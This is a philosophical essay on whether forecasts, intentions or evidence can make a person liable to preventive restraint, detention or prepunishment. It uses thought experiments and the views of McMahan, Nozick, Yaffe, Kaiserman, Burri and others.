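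She expects Caruso can meet the standard, because people widely agree that we may stop murderers and rapists from continuing to violate others' rights. That agreement supports detaining offenders, the subject of her article. It supports confining the boy much less, because he has committed no crime. Thoughtful people disagree about whether the state may lock him up, which is some reason to think the case for doing so is not beyond reasonable doubt.

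### People as hazards

Another objection is that the quarantine model treats people as hazards. The philosopher P. F. Strawson wrote that when someone behaves badly, we can resent what he did, which treats him as a person who can answer for it, or we can see him as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Herbert Morris argued that people have a right to be punished, because a state that regards wrongdoing as an illness will treat wrongdoers like animals.

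*Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity* (Elzein 2025) illustrates the worry with the novel *A Clockwork Orange*. A clinic makes Alex, a violent criminal, watch violent films while a drug makes him feel as if he is suffocating, so that he will come to find violence unbearable. The staff rarely speak to him, since what he thinks makes little difference to the treatment.

Elzein argues that this is dehumanising because it undermines Alex's ability to take responsibility, not because nobody blames him. She uses "taking responsibility" to mean making a sincere commitment about what one will do. People can do this without deserving blame if they fail, as when a child takes on the job of feeding the hamster. A public health approach could strengthen people's ability to take responsibility by improving education and treating mental illness.

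That answer is persuasive for an offender preparing for release. But suppose the boy with the genes turns eighteen and sincerely promises never to hurt anyone. His guards would have to disregard this, because they would be holding him on a forecast that he would kill regardless of any promise. Elzein objects to denying people the chance to take responsibility only when doing so is unnecessary, so she could accept his confinement if nothing else would save his victims. He would still suffer an indignity that a patient with typhoid does not, because confining the patient doesn't require anyone to doubt the patient's word.

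Douglas is not convinced that preventive detention has to be disrespectful. States put barriers down the middle of motorways to prevent head-on collisions, as they might do with equally dangerous animals, and this does not seem to insult drivers. Officials can also detain someone and still treat her as a rational person by talking to her about her reasons to behave differently. It also does not seem disrespectful for a tax authority to watch the very rich more closely if they are more likely to evade tax.

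He also considers whether it is disrespectful to act on a prediction of wrongdoing when the prediction is based on facts for which the person is not responsible, such as his age or sex. He replies that officials sometimes base their predictions on what a person has done or has said he will do. This is true of many offenders, but it doesn't help to justify confining the boy, who is not responsible for his genes.

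### Who pays for the restraint

People who hold this view must therefore accept that the person they restrain has a complaint. McMahan thinks we would owe the boy compensation that we would not owe convicted prisoners, and that we might have to go to considerable lengths to make his life as normal and happy as possible. This would be difficult because five-year-olds normally spend a lot of time with other children.

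In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) uses "preventive restraint" to cover any restriction meant to reduce the risk that someone will violate others' rights, such as having to report to an official once a week. He argues that those who impose a restriction to make themselves safer must compensate the restricted person for the resulting disadvantages, since that person might never have harmed anyone. This may be easy for minor restrictions, but a curfew would require substantial compensation.

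Nozick thinks it would be almost impossible to compensate someone for preventive detention. Perhaps the only way would be to set aside a pleasant area, fenced and guarded, with resort hotels and recreational facilities. The public could charge residents what they would normally pay for rent and food, but only if the residents could still earn about as much as before. If people tried to get sent there, that would show it was more than luxurious enough, though Nozick notes that luxury might not make up for living among dangerous people. He describes these resorts to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose building them.

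Nozick also asks why the public should not have to pay dangerous people a price they agree to for accepting restraint. He answers that nobody else can supply what the public wants. If the leader had to buy the mechanic's agreement to leave, for example, the mechanic could demand an enormous sum. Nozick would have her compensate the mechanic only for the disadvantages of leaving, which might mean eight months' pay and some help finding another job.

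A community of subsistence farmers could not afford a resort. Nozick would still let them restrain a very dangerous neighbour if they gave up enough of their own goods to be about as badly off as he was. Nozick doubts that restraint is legitimate at all when the harm depends on a choice the person has not yet made, and concludes that there is little, if any, scope for it.

Nozick expects the cost of compensation to discourage the public from restraining people, but it is not obvious who should pay. If the people who become safer have to pay, the doctor would pay most of the compensation for removing the mechanic, who was going to kill her. It seems fairer for the station's operator to pay, or for taxpayers to pay when a state detains someone.

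Whoever pays compensation for the restraint would save money if the restrained person turned out to be liable, because nobody owes a liable person compensation. If a government had to provide a resort for people who it merely expected would kill someone, but owed nothing to people already preparing to do so, it would have a strong incentive to find evidence of preparation.

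## Whether a wrong not yet done can count against a person

Suppose that on Thursday two men at the station are each 90 percent likely to kill the doctor in July. The mechanic has decided to do it and has copied her key. The electrician likes her and has never thought of hurting her, but a forecaster who knows his temperament, and how the winter will affect it, gives the same figure for him. McMahan and Ferzan would both say that only the mechanic is liable to removal. Since the probability is the same for both men, McMahan and Ferzan have to explain in some other way why an intention makes a person liable when a forecast does not.

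The boldest argument that a future wrong can count against a person comes from the debate about prepunishment, which means punishing someone for a crime before he commits it. Most people think punishment depends on a past wrong even more strictly than defence does. If punishment can come before the wrong, it is harder to explain why a person must already have done wrong to be liable to preventive harm.

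### Paying for a crime in advance

Christopher New started the debate in 1992 with *Time and Punishment*. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, quotes its central case. Ben is a traffic policeman in Alaska, and Algy is an eccentric motorist. Both know that Algy will break the speed limit on a remote stretch of road at 10.31 tomorrow morning. Algy radios Ben and offers to pay the fine before he commits the offence, provided Ben issues the summons now. If Ben waits until afterwards, Algy will leave the country and never pay.

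Greene (2022) reports in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* that New expected most people to think Ben should refuse, but called this intuition "mere prejudice". New compared punishment to payment for goods, which customers can justly make before or after receiving them, depending on custom and agreement. He thought a society could likewise punish offenders before or after their crimes. In his view, people object to prepunishment only because they doubt that the police could know what someone will do tomorrow.

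Algy's offer makes the case easier to accept than it should be, because he has agreed to the terms and a speeding fine is rather like a fee. Kaiserman (2023), in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, removes both features. In his version, Ben arrests Algy and imprisons him for a night against his will, because Ben knows he will have no chance to punish Algy justifiably later. In the morning Ben releases Algy, who speeds as predicted. Kaiserman thinks there is nothing wrong with this in principle, though he expects that the right conditions will hardly ever arise.

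The natural reply that Algy is innocent while he is in the cell assumes what New denies, if "innocent" means only that he has not committed the crime yet. Kaiserman also thinks people can deserve things because of what they have yet to do. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before he sets out. If he backs out at the last minute, many people would feel he never deserved it, which suggests that the praise was for the mission rather than for volunteering.

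This example gives less support than it seems to for counting a forecast for or against someone, because the soldier has already volunteered. A soldier who had never heard of the mission would not get a medal just because he was certain to volunteer for it next month. Algy, too, already intends to speed. When a future act seems to count for or against someone, he has usually committed himself to it already, as the mechanic has but the electrician has not.

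Tomlin distinguishes two defences of prepunishment. On the first, Algy already deserves punishment because he will commit a speeding offence. The second treats the punishment as a debt. Algy deserves nothing yet, so Ben does him an injustice, which Algy puts right by speeding in the morning. This second defence is closer to New's comparison with payment, but it would not make the electrician liable. Anyone who accepts it has to concede that the leader does the electrician an injustice on Thursday.

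Tomlin also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Statman. If we know that a man will commit murder in certain circumstances, we know he is the kind of person who would, and perhaps he deserves punishment for that. But then anyone who would kill in those circumstances deserves punishment too, even if they never face them. McMahan denied for much the same reason that a disposition to obey wrongful orders makes a person liable.

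### Free will and prediction

Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, argues that compatibilists have no principled way to resist prepunishment. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely even if determinism is true, meaning that earlier causes fix everything they do. Suppose determinism is true and the police, who can predict everyone's actions perfectly, know that Smith will commit a crime next week. A compatibilist will agree that Smith will do it freely and be to blame for it. She seems to have no reason to delay punishing him in case he changes his mind, because the police know he won't. But ordinary morality requires us to let him decide up to the last moment, out of respect for him as a person. Smilansky concludes that compatibilism is much more radical than people usually think.

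Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replies that the problem comes from perfect prediction, not from determinism. Suppose that determinism is false, that Smith has the strongest kind of free will anyone could want, and that the police have a time machine. They travel to next week, watch him commit the crime, and come back to arrest him. He could still decide not to do it, but they know he will. So people who think free will is incompatible with determinism face the same problem.

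Beebee seems right about this. If she is, we cannot use a theory of free will to decide whether the electrician is liable, and anyone who thinks he isn't needs a different reason.

### Whether the future is actual

The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe offers an argument that does not depend on free will. His paper *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality* (2011) starts from a claim that even New would accept, that it is unjust to punish Algy for a crime he never commits, even if he would have committed it had things gone slightly differently. Yaffe calls this the Actuality Principle: punishing a person for a crime is just only if that person actually commits it.

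Yaffe thinks the comparison with payment fails because no such principle applies to buying things, as people can properly pay for goods that are not yet actual. New could answer that a shop has to refund a customer who pays for a sofa that never arrives, so advance payment also depends on what happens later. The comparison is stronger than Yaffe suggests, although Ben could refund a fine more easily than he could make up for a night in prison.

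Whether prepunishment violates the Actuality Principle depends on whether a future crime is already actual. Yaffe describes three views about this.

| View | What is actual | What follows for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Only the present | Punishing a future crime violates the principle, but so does punishing a past one. |
| Four-dimensionalism | The past, present and future, just as distant places are as real as nearby ones | Punishing a future crime does not violate the principle. |
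| The asymmetry view | The past and present, while the future becomes actual as time passes | Punishing a future crime violates the principle, but punishing a past one does not. |

Yaffe leaves open which view is correct and argues that Ben doesn't know. For all Ben knows, punishing Algy tonight is as bad as punishing him for a crime he commits only in some other possible world. Because reasonable people accept the asymmetry view, there is reasonable doubt about whether prepunishment is just. This doubt remains even if Ben becomes certain that Algy will speed, since he may be certain only that something not yet actual will become actual.

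The same reasoning might seem to rule out ordinary punishment, because presentism could be true and past crimes would then not be actual. Yaffe replies that judges may rely on common sense when metaphysicians disagree, and it is common sense that the past is actual, but not that the future is. He also replies to Smilansky that a future event can be certain to happen, given earlier causes, without being actual yet, so compatibilists can object to prepunishment as well as anyone.

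These arguments rely too heavily on the word "actual". On the asymmetry view, neither a crime that will happen tomorrow nor one that will never happen exists tonight, but the two still differ in a way that could matter. A presentist, who thinks that last year's murder is not actual, can still distinguish a man who committed it from one who didn't, and New can likewise distinguish a man who will speed from one who won't. If there is no fact yet about what Algy will do, nobody can know that he will speed, and Kaiserman points out that the question of prepunishing him then does not arise.

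### Crimes that never happen

The Actuality Principle is plausible whatever one thinks about time, and it matters more for prevention than for New's case. Algy does speed in the end, but if the leader sends the electrician home, there is no murder. If removing the electrician were a punishment for murder, it would punish him for something he never does, so he would never come to deserve it. Yaffe says that, for a retributivist, this is worse than punishing someone who later commits the crime, and no different from punishing the innocent.

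People judge preventive measures the opposite way. Removing the electrician looks better if it saves the doctor than if he returns and kills her anyway. Yaffe attributes the difference to the purposes of prevention and punishment. Saving the doctor can justify harming the electrician preventively, but it cannot help justify punishing him for the murder that the punishment prevents.

So even if New is right about Algy, the leader cannot treat the electrician as a murderer who has not killed yet. Kaiserman does not claim otherwise. He thinks it is a mistake to call preventive detention prepunishment, because when detention works, there is no crime to punish.

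Kaiserman does, however, offer an argument on which a forecast might count against someone who intends no harm. It builds on the legal philosopher Victor Tadros's view that wrongdoers acquire duties to bear costs to protect their victims, and that others may enforce these duties. In Kaiserman's example, with the names changed, Anna is about to punch Victor, who can avoid the blow only by pulling Boris in front of him. Boris does not intend to hurt anyone, but he is a loyal mafia enforcer. Victor knows that tomorrow Boris's boss will order Boris to punch him, and that Boris will obey and then leave the country. Kaiserman thinks Victor may use Boris as a shield now, because Boris will later have a duty to bear that sort of cost for him. He compares this to the rule in many countries that a buyer may sue for breach of contract before the goods are due if the seller clearly isn't going to deliver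 them.

The case is appealing partly because Boris works as an enforcer. Like McMahan's soldiers, he has put himself in a position where he will obey wrongful orders. If he were a librarian who was going to punch Victor tomorrow in a quarrel that had not yet started, it would be much less clear that Victor could use him as a shield.

The case also depends on Boris throwing the punch. If Anna's blow breaks his arm and he spends tomorrow in hospital, he never wrongs Victor and never acquires the duty that was supposed to justify using him. Successful preventive harm always removes the future wrong, so Kaiserman's argument cannot show that the electrician is liable to removal, even if it is right about Boris.

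### A penalty one could have avoided

Yaffe supports the Actuality Principle with an idea from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German philosopher, about how obligation differs from mere coercion. Both can involve a threat, but a person who breaks a rule he had an obligation to follow has to acknowledge that the penalty is just, "since he might of himself have avoided it, had he followed that rule".

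Yaffe is most interested in a person's acknowledgement that his punishment is just. To acknowledge this, he must be able to own the act, which means seeing it as something he did and that counts in a moral assessment of him. John McCain would have been president if he had won the 2008 election, but he could not be proud of having won it. Similarly, a man who knows he will break a promise tomorrow may dread doing so, but Yaffe thinks he cannot feel guilty about it yet.

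Kaiserman is less sure that people can have such feelings only after doing wrong. He imagines that a night in prison convinces Algy that speeding is wrong. Algy still knows that one day he will be late for something and speed again, and he sincerely regrets this. That seems possible, but perhaps Algy regrets his weak will, which he already has, rather than the future speeding.

Pufendorf's remark about avoiding the penalty is more useful here. The mechanic could have avoided removal by rejecting the idea of killing the doctor, or by leaving her key alone. The electrician has had no such opportunity, because the idea of murder has never occurred to him.

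Nothing the electrician does in July can change what the leader does on Thursday, and once she has put him on the plane, he will never face the choice she is holding against him. Someone who would act on the forecast might reply that he did have a way to avoid removal, because if he were going to control himself in July, the forecaster would have predicted that and the leader would have left him alone. This may be true, but it doesn't give him anything he can do to avoid removal.

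The same difficulty affects prepunishment as a deterrent. A man with his finger on the trigger can reason that if the police were going to punish him in advance, they would have done it by now. Kaiserman shows that this is not the end of the matter. He sorts murderers into four groups and gives the probability that a given murderer belongs to each:

- *p₁*: the police could punish him either before or after the crime.
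- *p₂*: they could punish him only before it.
- *p₃*: they could punish him only after it.
- *p₄*: they could never punish him.

If the police only punish people afterwards, someone considering murder should expect punishment with probability *p₁* + *p₃*. If they also prepunish everyone they could not punish later, the probability rises to *p₁* + *p₂* + *p₃*. A man about to shoot knows that the police have not prepunished him, so he can rule out being in the *p₂* group. His probability of punishment is then (*p₁* + *p₃*) / (*p₁* + *p₃* + *p₄*). If the four values are 50, 10, 20 and 20 percent, the probability of punishment is 70 percent without prepunishment, 80 percent with it, and about 78 percent for the man about to shoot.

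So prepunishment could deter him a little. But Kaiserman admits that the police could get the same 78 percent by sending a letter to everyone whom they could punish only in advance. A man who received no letter could rule out that group too, and nobody would have to go to prison early. Kaiserman therefore relies on incentives that work sooner. The prospect of prepunishment might discourage people from plotting or holding grudges, and encourage parents and teachers to keep children out of trouble. These incentives can affect people only through choices they make before the crime, so they would not have helped the electrician, who had no idea that there was anything to avoid.

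### Imminence when the wrong is certain

Yaffe argues that in some cases imminence matters even when we know that the wrong will happen and that only force can stop it. If so, imminence is more than a sign that force is necessary.

Yaffe considers preventive harms that match what the person would have deserved for the crime, where the match is part of the justification. A woman who kills an attacker might say that he was going to kill her and got what he deserved. Strictly speaking, she would be wrong, because he never committed the murder for which he would have deserved death. Yaffe still calls such cases "Deserved Preventions", and asks why it should matter what someone would have deserved for a crime that did not happen.

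Yaffe answers by comparing two outcomes. If nobody intervenes, the mechanic kills the doctor and then suffers a harm he deserves. If the leader intervenes, the mechanic suffers the same harm without deserving it, and the doctor lives. The leader should intervene, but if she cares about desert, she should also want to depart as little as possible from a world in which people get what they deserve. Yaffe thinks the departure is smaller the closer the mechanic comes to committing the murder. Other things being equal, it would then be better to stop him outside the doctor's door in July than in February, even if everyone knew in February that he would get there.

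Other considerations can outweigh the benefit of waiting, and at the station they surely do, since the leader's only chance is on Thursday. Yaffe applies the same reasoning to a woman who kills her abusive husband in his sleep. A court may be right to acquit her, but Yaffe thinks that in one important sense she has wronged her husband, who did not deserve to die for a killing he had not committed.

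Yaffe considers a good objection to this. If the mechanic does not deserve the harm in February or in July, why should it matter that he is closer to deserving it in July? A red shirt resembles red trousers more than a green shirt does, but that gives someone who needs trousers no reason to buy it. Yaffe replies that a person about to do wrong can feel something like guilt, and can come closer to owning the act than someone whose wrong is months away.

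Yaffe admits that he is relying on introspection. For further support, he cites research on how people value future rewards. A person might value $100 at $10 when it is a year away and at $11 when it is a day away, so nearly all of the increase comes on the last day. Yaffe suggests that people's sense of owning a future act may also rise sharply just before they do it.

Impatience about money is weak evidence about guilt. A man who has planned a murder for months may own it far more fully than a man who is about to hit someone with a bottle in a bar fight. If owning the act is what matters, having decided on it seems more important than being close to doing it. That would distinguish the two men at the station on Thursday, because the mechanic can think of the killing as his own plan, whereas the electrician would not know what the leader was talking about. So Yaffe's argument may support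 requiring intention better than it supports requiring imminence.

Yaffe's argument is also about desert, but McMahan's distracted driver can be liable to a harm she does not deserve. Someone who agrees with McMahan about the driver can accept everything Yaffe says about desert and still deny that waiting for an attack to become imminent affects whether the attacker is liable.

### The chance to change one's mind

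In 1994, Smilansky argued that prepunishment fails to respect people because they still have a "window of moral opportunity" in which to remain innocent. New replied the following year that if we know someone will not use this opportunity, waiting is an empty gesture. In New's view, punishing him in advance acknowledges how he will choose without ignoring his ability to choose well.

Kaiserman quotes this exchange and sides with New. Suppose Algy owns a time machine and could go back and burn his car before any of his past offences, but never will. Nobody would say that the police must let him off because he could still prevent those crimes. Kaiserman sees no reason why an ability that we know someone won't use should protect him from punishment for a future crime when it doesn't for a past one.

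Yaffe also doubts that respect for a person requires waiting until he acts. He thinks it is patronising to tell a man who has firmly resolved to do something that he may feel differently later. The possibility that a person will change his mind weakens the case for preventive harm, in Yaffe's view, but only because it makes it harder to count the future act as his own.

These replies are most convincing about people who have made up their minds. When the leader acts on the mechanic's decision, she takes him at his word. The electrician has not decided anything, so she cannot claim to be taking him at his word. She would be putting what he is going to think and want ahead of what he thinks and wants now, which seems at least as patronising as telling the mechanic that he may feel differently in May.

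In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers the principle that nobody may forbid an act that is harmless unless the agent later makes another wrongful decision. The principle makes an exception for acts that the agent has planned as a step toward the wrong. Under this principle, the leader may stop the mechanic from copying the key, but she may not stop someone from signing on for the winter merely because he might later decide to kill. It would also protect most of the soldiers whom McMahan considers liable because they enlisted.

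Nozick argues that a country may defend itself against a neighbour that is about to use a device with a small chance of devastating it, but may not attack a neighbour that is merely growing stronger, even if that neighbour is equally likely to decide to invade one day. Since the probabilities are equal, they cannot explain the difference. The first neighbour has nothing further to decide once it has used the device, whereas the second would still have to choose war.

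The principle has trouble with people who know that they are going to choose badly. Suppose a man has beaten somebody up each of the last five times he got drunk, and now he orders a whisky. He isn't planning a fight, and any violence would depend on a later decision, but the landlord is surely entitled to refuse him. Nozick could reasonably answer that ordering the drink is itself wrong because the man knows what tends to follow. This answer still counts a choice against him. The electrician has made no comparable choice unless he knew how the winter would affect him.

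McMahan's argument about deliberation suggests a different reply to people who would leave the mechanic's moral opportunity open. While it is open, the doctor has to bear a risk that the mechanic wrongfully created. This reply is strong in the mechanic's case because he has already used his opportunity to decide on murder. The doctor should not have to bear that risk all winter just because the mechanic might choose better in May.

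The reply fails in the electrician's case because he has not wrongfully created any risk. On Thursday he is as innocent as the doctor, so the leader can decide which of them should bear a burden only by comparing the burdens. This comparison could justify putting him on the plane as the lesser evil, with compensation, but it would not make him liable.

The electrician will be to blame for the doctor's death only if the leader does nothing, so that blame is a poor reason to place the burden on him rather than on the doctor. If the leader stops him, he will never have done anything blameworthy, and only a temperament he did not choose will remain. In successful self-defence, by contrast, the attacker never kills his victim but has still attacked her. The mechanic, too, will have plotted a murder even if he never commits one.

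### Is an intention only evidence?

Someone could still argue that an intention matters only because it shows what a person will do. Greene argues that part of the criminal law can be read this way, and he compares two stories. In one, clairvoyants tell the police that John is plotting to murder his former wife, and the police arrest him at home for "future murder". In the other, John's friends report the plot, and detectives follow him to her house and arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches with a gun. Greene thinks the stories differ only in the source of the evidence and the name of the crime. In both, the police act on a belief about what John would have done.

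Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states borrow from, an attempt requires that a person intend the crime and take a "substantial step" toward it, such as lying in wait for the victim. Greene describes two ways to interpret this rule. The law may punish a would-be murderer for the murder he would have committed, and treat his intention and his step merely as standard evidence that he would have committed it. Or it may punish him for what he did, which was to take that step with that intention. Beebee makes a similar point about British terrorism law. She says one can see the requirement of preparation as merely reflecting how prosecutors find out what will happen if they do not intervene, though she does not say one should.

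The code also gives a defence to people who completely and voluntarily abandon their plans. This fits the idea that intentions are evidence, since someone who gives up shows that he would not have gone through with it. But it also fits the idea that he did wrong by plotting and that there is no longer enough reason to punish him. We therefore can't use the defence to decide which interpretation is right. To show that some real punishments are prepunishments, Greene needs only the weaker claim that each interpretation is plausible and sometimes fits the statutes.

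Neither of his stories involves a forecast alone, because John is already plotting when the clairvoyants report him. A better test would separate the intention from the danger. Suppose the cook has decided to kill the doctor but will certainly lose his nerve, while the electrician has made no such decision but will certainly kill her. If an intention were only evidence of what someone will do, the cook's decision would no longer count against him once we knew he would not go through with it. But if the doctor found out about the decision, she would have a serious grievance against the cook, and she would not yet have one against the electrician.

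So an intention counts against a person regardless of what it predicts. That does not by itself make the cook liable to removal, because he is no threat to the doctor and removing him would not protect her. McMahan and Ferzan can say that liability needs both a danger and a wrongful choice. A forecast can show that the electrician is dangerous, but predicting that he will make a wrongful choice does not mean he has made one.

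### What would settle the dispute

Whether a wrong not yet done can count against the electrician depends on why people lose their rights through their choices. One possibility is that losing rights this way gives people some control over what others may do to them, since they can keep their rights by choosing well. In that case, a forecast can never replace a choice, because the electrician cannot control what somebody predicts about a decision he has not faced. The other possibility is that a choice matters only because it identifies the person who would be responsible for the harm if nobody intervened. A certain forecast identifies him just as well, so the electrician would be liable too. A theory of time or free will would not settle this disagreement, and neither would more accurate forecasts, because it remains even if the forecast is certain.

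We can test these explanations by asking what the leader owes each man afterwards. Suppose she sends both men home, and it later becomes certain that each would have killed the doctor. Both ask for their lost pay. The mechanic's request is outrageous. The electrician says that he liked the doctor, had never thought of hurting her, and lost eight months' wages for her safety. If the forecast made him liable, his claim is no better than the mechanic's. That is hard to believe, and anyone who accepts it has to explain why we should not also refuse compensation to a typhoid carrier. Replying that the electrician would have chosen to kill is not enough, because he, like the carrier, had made no wrongful choice when the leader restrained him.

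## Whether liability follows the facts or the evidence

The mechanic and the electrician would both have killed the doctor, so removing either man saves her life. But people who restrain others to prevent a wrong will sometimes restrain someone who would never have committed it. The cook, for example, has decided to kill the doctor but would lose his nerve in May. On Thursday the leader reads about the decision in the cook's diary and puts him on the plane, and nobody knows that he would never have attacked her.

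The leader did what any sensible person would have done. It is much less clear whether she wronged the cook, and philosophers who agree that an intention can make someone liable may still disagree about whether he was liable.

### Two senses of "justified"

In *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, Strawser quotes a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the beliefs that the evidence gives us decisive reason to hold were true. The same distinction applies to justification. If a factory mislabels a bottle of poison and a pharmacist sells it as cough syrup, she is justified relative to her evidence but not relative to the facts.

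The leader is in the same position as the pharmacist. Her evidence justified removing the cook, although removing him prevented no harm. Few people would blame her, but that doesn't settle whether the cook had lost his right to stay.

It also matters whose evidence we use. The cook has evidence about whether he is acting wrongly, and the leader has evidence about what the cook will do. Philosophers have called accounts based on either kind of evidence "evidence-relative". Judging liability by the cook's evidence protects people who made reasonable mistakes about their own conduct, but using the leader's evidence exposes people to liability when someone else made a reasonable mistake about them.

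### People who would not have acted

McMahan judges liability by the facts. When a government is planning an unjust war, some of its soldiers will have left the army before the order comes, some will be ill or busy with other duties, and a few will refuse to fight. He thinks soldiers in these groups are not liable to preventive attack, even if nobody can tell them apart from the rest. Only a lesser-evil justification could make killing them permissible.

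McMahan answers the worry that this makes liability a matter of luck by saying that a liable soldier took a foreseeable risk by enlisting and would obey the order. This reply works well when a soldier escapes liability by refusing, but less well when she escapes it through illness or injury. Suppose two friends enlist and would both obey, but one will be in hospital with a broken leg when the order comes tonight. On McMahan's account, only the other is liable, and the difference between them is pure luck. He can accept this because liability, unlike desert, depends on whether harming someone would avert a threat, and killing the friend in hospital would not avert one.

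By the same reasoning, the cook was not liable, because he was going to lose his nerve. But McMahan also holds that an intention makes someone liable by raising the objective risk to the victim, and a risk can be real even if the harm never happens. He therefore counts soldiers who go armed into a war zone for an unjust cause as liable even if they never harm anyone (McMahan 2011, *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*).

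So the relevant facts include how likely a harm was, as well as whether it would have happened. If it was already settled on Thursday that the cook would back out, he put the doctor at no risk. If it was not yet settled, he did put the doctor at risk, and he may have been liable after all. The leader cannot find out which is true.

### Judging people by their own evidence

Strawser thinks that people cannot become liable by doing what is permissible on the evidence they have. He gives two practical reasons. Soldiers fighting for a just cause would not become liable by killing someone they reasonably but wrongly took to be liable. They could also judge their enemies more easily, by asking what those enemies had reason to believe about their own war. *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution* (Strawser 2023) sets the general condition that people are liable only if they violate evidence-relative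 norms in connection with the threat that others want to avert.

Burri (2021), in *Defensive Liability*, offers a deeper reason. When someone becomes liable, others may treat him in ways that his rights would normally forbid, and she thinks they should be able to justify this to him. They have a good justification if he did something he should have known was wrong, but a poor one if he acted impeccably and was unlucky. She therefore suggests that people become liable only if their actions are impermissible in light of their evidence or beliefs and also threaten harm that is unjustified on the facts.

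This would exempt the recruit who joined a decent army for good reasons, since she did nothing she should have known was wrong, but not a man who kills an innocent person because somebody is holding a gun to his head. He may have a full excuse, but he knows he is acting impermissibly.

Burri admits that her proposal has an awkward result in Duped Soldiers. A totalitarian regime has used subtle and thorough lies to convince some young soldiers that the regime is good and that neighbouring countries keep attacking it. It orders them to shell a village of innocent civilians, which they justifiably believe is a terrorist camp. A neutral peacekeeping force can save the villagers only by killing the soldiers. If the soldiers are not liable, the peacekeepers apparently have to let them fire. The peacekeepers might have a lesser-evil justification for killing them if the village were large enough,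 but it is hard to believe that whether they may save the villagers depends on whether there are three or thirty.

The cook can't avoid liability by appealing to his own evidence, because he knew that deciding to kill the doctor was wrong. But Burri also requires a threat of unjustified harm, and there was in fact none if the cook was certain to back out. Her account adds a condition for liability and doesn't make anyone liable merely because others reasonably believe that he is dangerous.

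The philosopher Jonathan Quong instead asks what a person's choice assumes about the people it might harm. As Burri describes his view, a careful driver whose car goes out of control is not liable, because driving does not involve treating pedestrians as though they had fewer rights than other people. Someone who shoots an apparent attacker does treat him that way, so if he turns out to be harmless, the shooter is liable, however good her evidence was. Christie (2022) argues in *Mortal Mistakes* that Quong has not shown that his account is better than one based on culpability.

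On Quong's view, if the leader could justify putting the cook on the plane as the lesser evil, her mistake about him would not make her liable, because she would not have to assume that he had lost any rights. Shooting him could not be the lesser evil, since it would take one life to save one, so she would have to rely on his being liable. If she were wrong about that, she could become liable herself. Quong's account therefore makes mistakes more dangerous for the person using force in just the cases where the force is most severe.

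### Judging people by someone else's evidence

van der Vossen (2016), in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, thinks that what matters is the evidence of the person using force. In one of his cases, Vince's car breaks down and he knocks on Annie's door for help. The police have warned her about an escaped murderer, and Vince fits the description perfectly because he is the murderer's twin. Annie attacks him in what she reasonably believes is self-defence. Van der Vossen concludes that Vince was liable.

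He argues for this with a second case. Annie has to stop a bomber who will kill at least a hundred people. One option would kill only the bomber, another would kill him and five innocent people, and a third would kill him and ninety-five innocent people. Annie knows how to carry out the second option, but she cannot tell the other two apart. If what she ought to do depended on the facts, she ought to kill only the bomber. But she could try to do this only by taking a 50 percent chance of killing ninety-five innocent people. That would be horribly irresponsible, so she ought to choose the option that kills five.

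Van der Vossen infers that what Annie ought to do about Vince also depends on her evidence. He thinks that if she does nothing wrong by attacking Vince, it is hard to see how she could be violating his rights, and that if she is not violating them, Vince is liable.

The bomb case shows that we should not tell people to act on facts they cannot know, but it also counts against the last step of the argument. Annie ought to choose the option that kills five people, yet nobody would say that the five are liable. She overrides their rights for a good reason. Van der Vossen's inference is meant to hold "other things equal", which sets aside this case, but it still shows that a person can wrong somebody by doing what she ought to do. We need some further reason to think that Vince, who only wanted help with his car, has lost his rights when the five have kept theirs.

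Helen Frowe holds that the evidence determines whether Annie may use force and the facts determine whether Vince is liable to it. Van der Vossen rejects this view, objecting that it leaves Vince just as exposed to attack. That is true during the attack, but if Vince survives, his liability affects whether he can ask Annie to pay his hospital bill, and it would be very odd if he couldn't.

Even for van der Vossen, someone who looks dangerous is liable only if the defender is justified in believing that they are about to violate someone's rights, or have culpably acted in a way that would violate them if it succeeded. He includes the second condition to cover a hitman whose gun jams. The cook's diary might satisfy it, since van der Vossen counts culpable decisions. A forecast on Thursday that the electrician will turn violent in July satisfies neither condition, unless "about to" can cover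 several months.

### The actor and the horror fan

Unlike Vince, some people make themselves look like murderers. McMahan imagines a man who enjoys being terrified by trashy horror films. As a treat, his friends hire a large actor to put on a leather mask and pretend to be about to kill him. They plan to jump out at the last moment and reveal the joke, but the man happens to be carrying a pistol and shoots the actor dead before they can.

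McMahan is unsure whether the actor was liable to be killed. Suppose an armed passer-by knows everything and can save the actor only by shooting the horror fan. McMahan thinks the passer-by should let the fan shoot, because the actor knowingly caused the fan's mistake and is more responsible for the fact that one of them must die. That suggests the actor is liable. Yet McMahan finds it hard to believe that someone could become liable to be killed merely by trying to frighten a person he was never going to hurt. McMahan thinks that if the actor is liable at all, it is because his behaviour was culpable.

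A similar case persuaded McMahan to revise his theory. He used to think that anyone who attacked a non-liable person could become liable himself, even if his mistake was reasonable. He now thinks this is false when the person attacked is responsible for the mistake. If a practical joker convincingly pretends to be about to commit a murder, the person he seems about to kill does not become liable by shooting at him. McMahan adds that a joker who was only wounded would not seem to have a justified complaint.

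Bolinger (2017), in *Reasonable mistakes and regulative norms*, describes a real shooting with some of the same features. Edmund Joubran was working in a corner shop when two men came in, and one of them pointed a gun at him and demanded cash. Joubran thought they might kill him, so he drew a pistol and shot one of the men dead. The robber's gun turned out to be a realistic toy. It is easier to say that the robber was liable than that the actor was, because the robber was culpably using Joubran's fear to get money.

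McMahan uses the actor to think about soldiers who look as if they will fight in an unjust war but would not. They chose to join the army, so they are partly responsible for the other side's mistake. He considers three effects this might have:

- It might make them liable to attack. He thinks this is even harder to believe of them than of the actor, since they may not be culpable at all.
- They might not be liable but lose the right to kill in self-defence, because they led their attackers to make a reasonable mistake and should not make them pay for it.
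- They might still be wronged, but less seriously. Their deaths would then count for less when someone judges whether an attack is proportionate.

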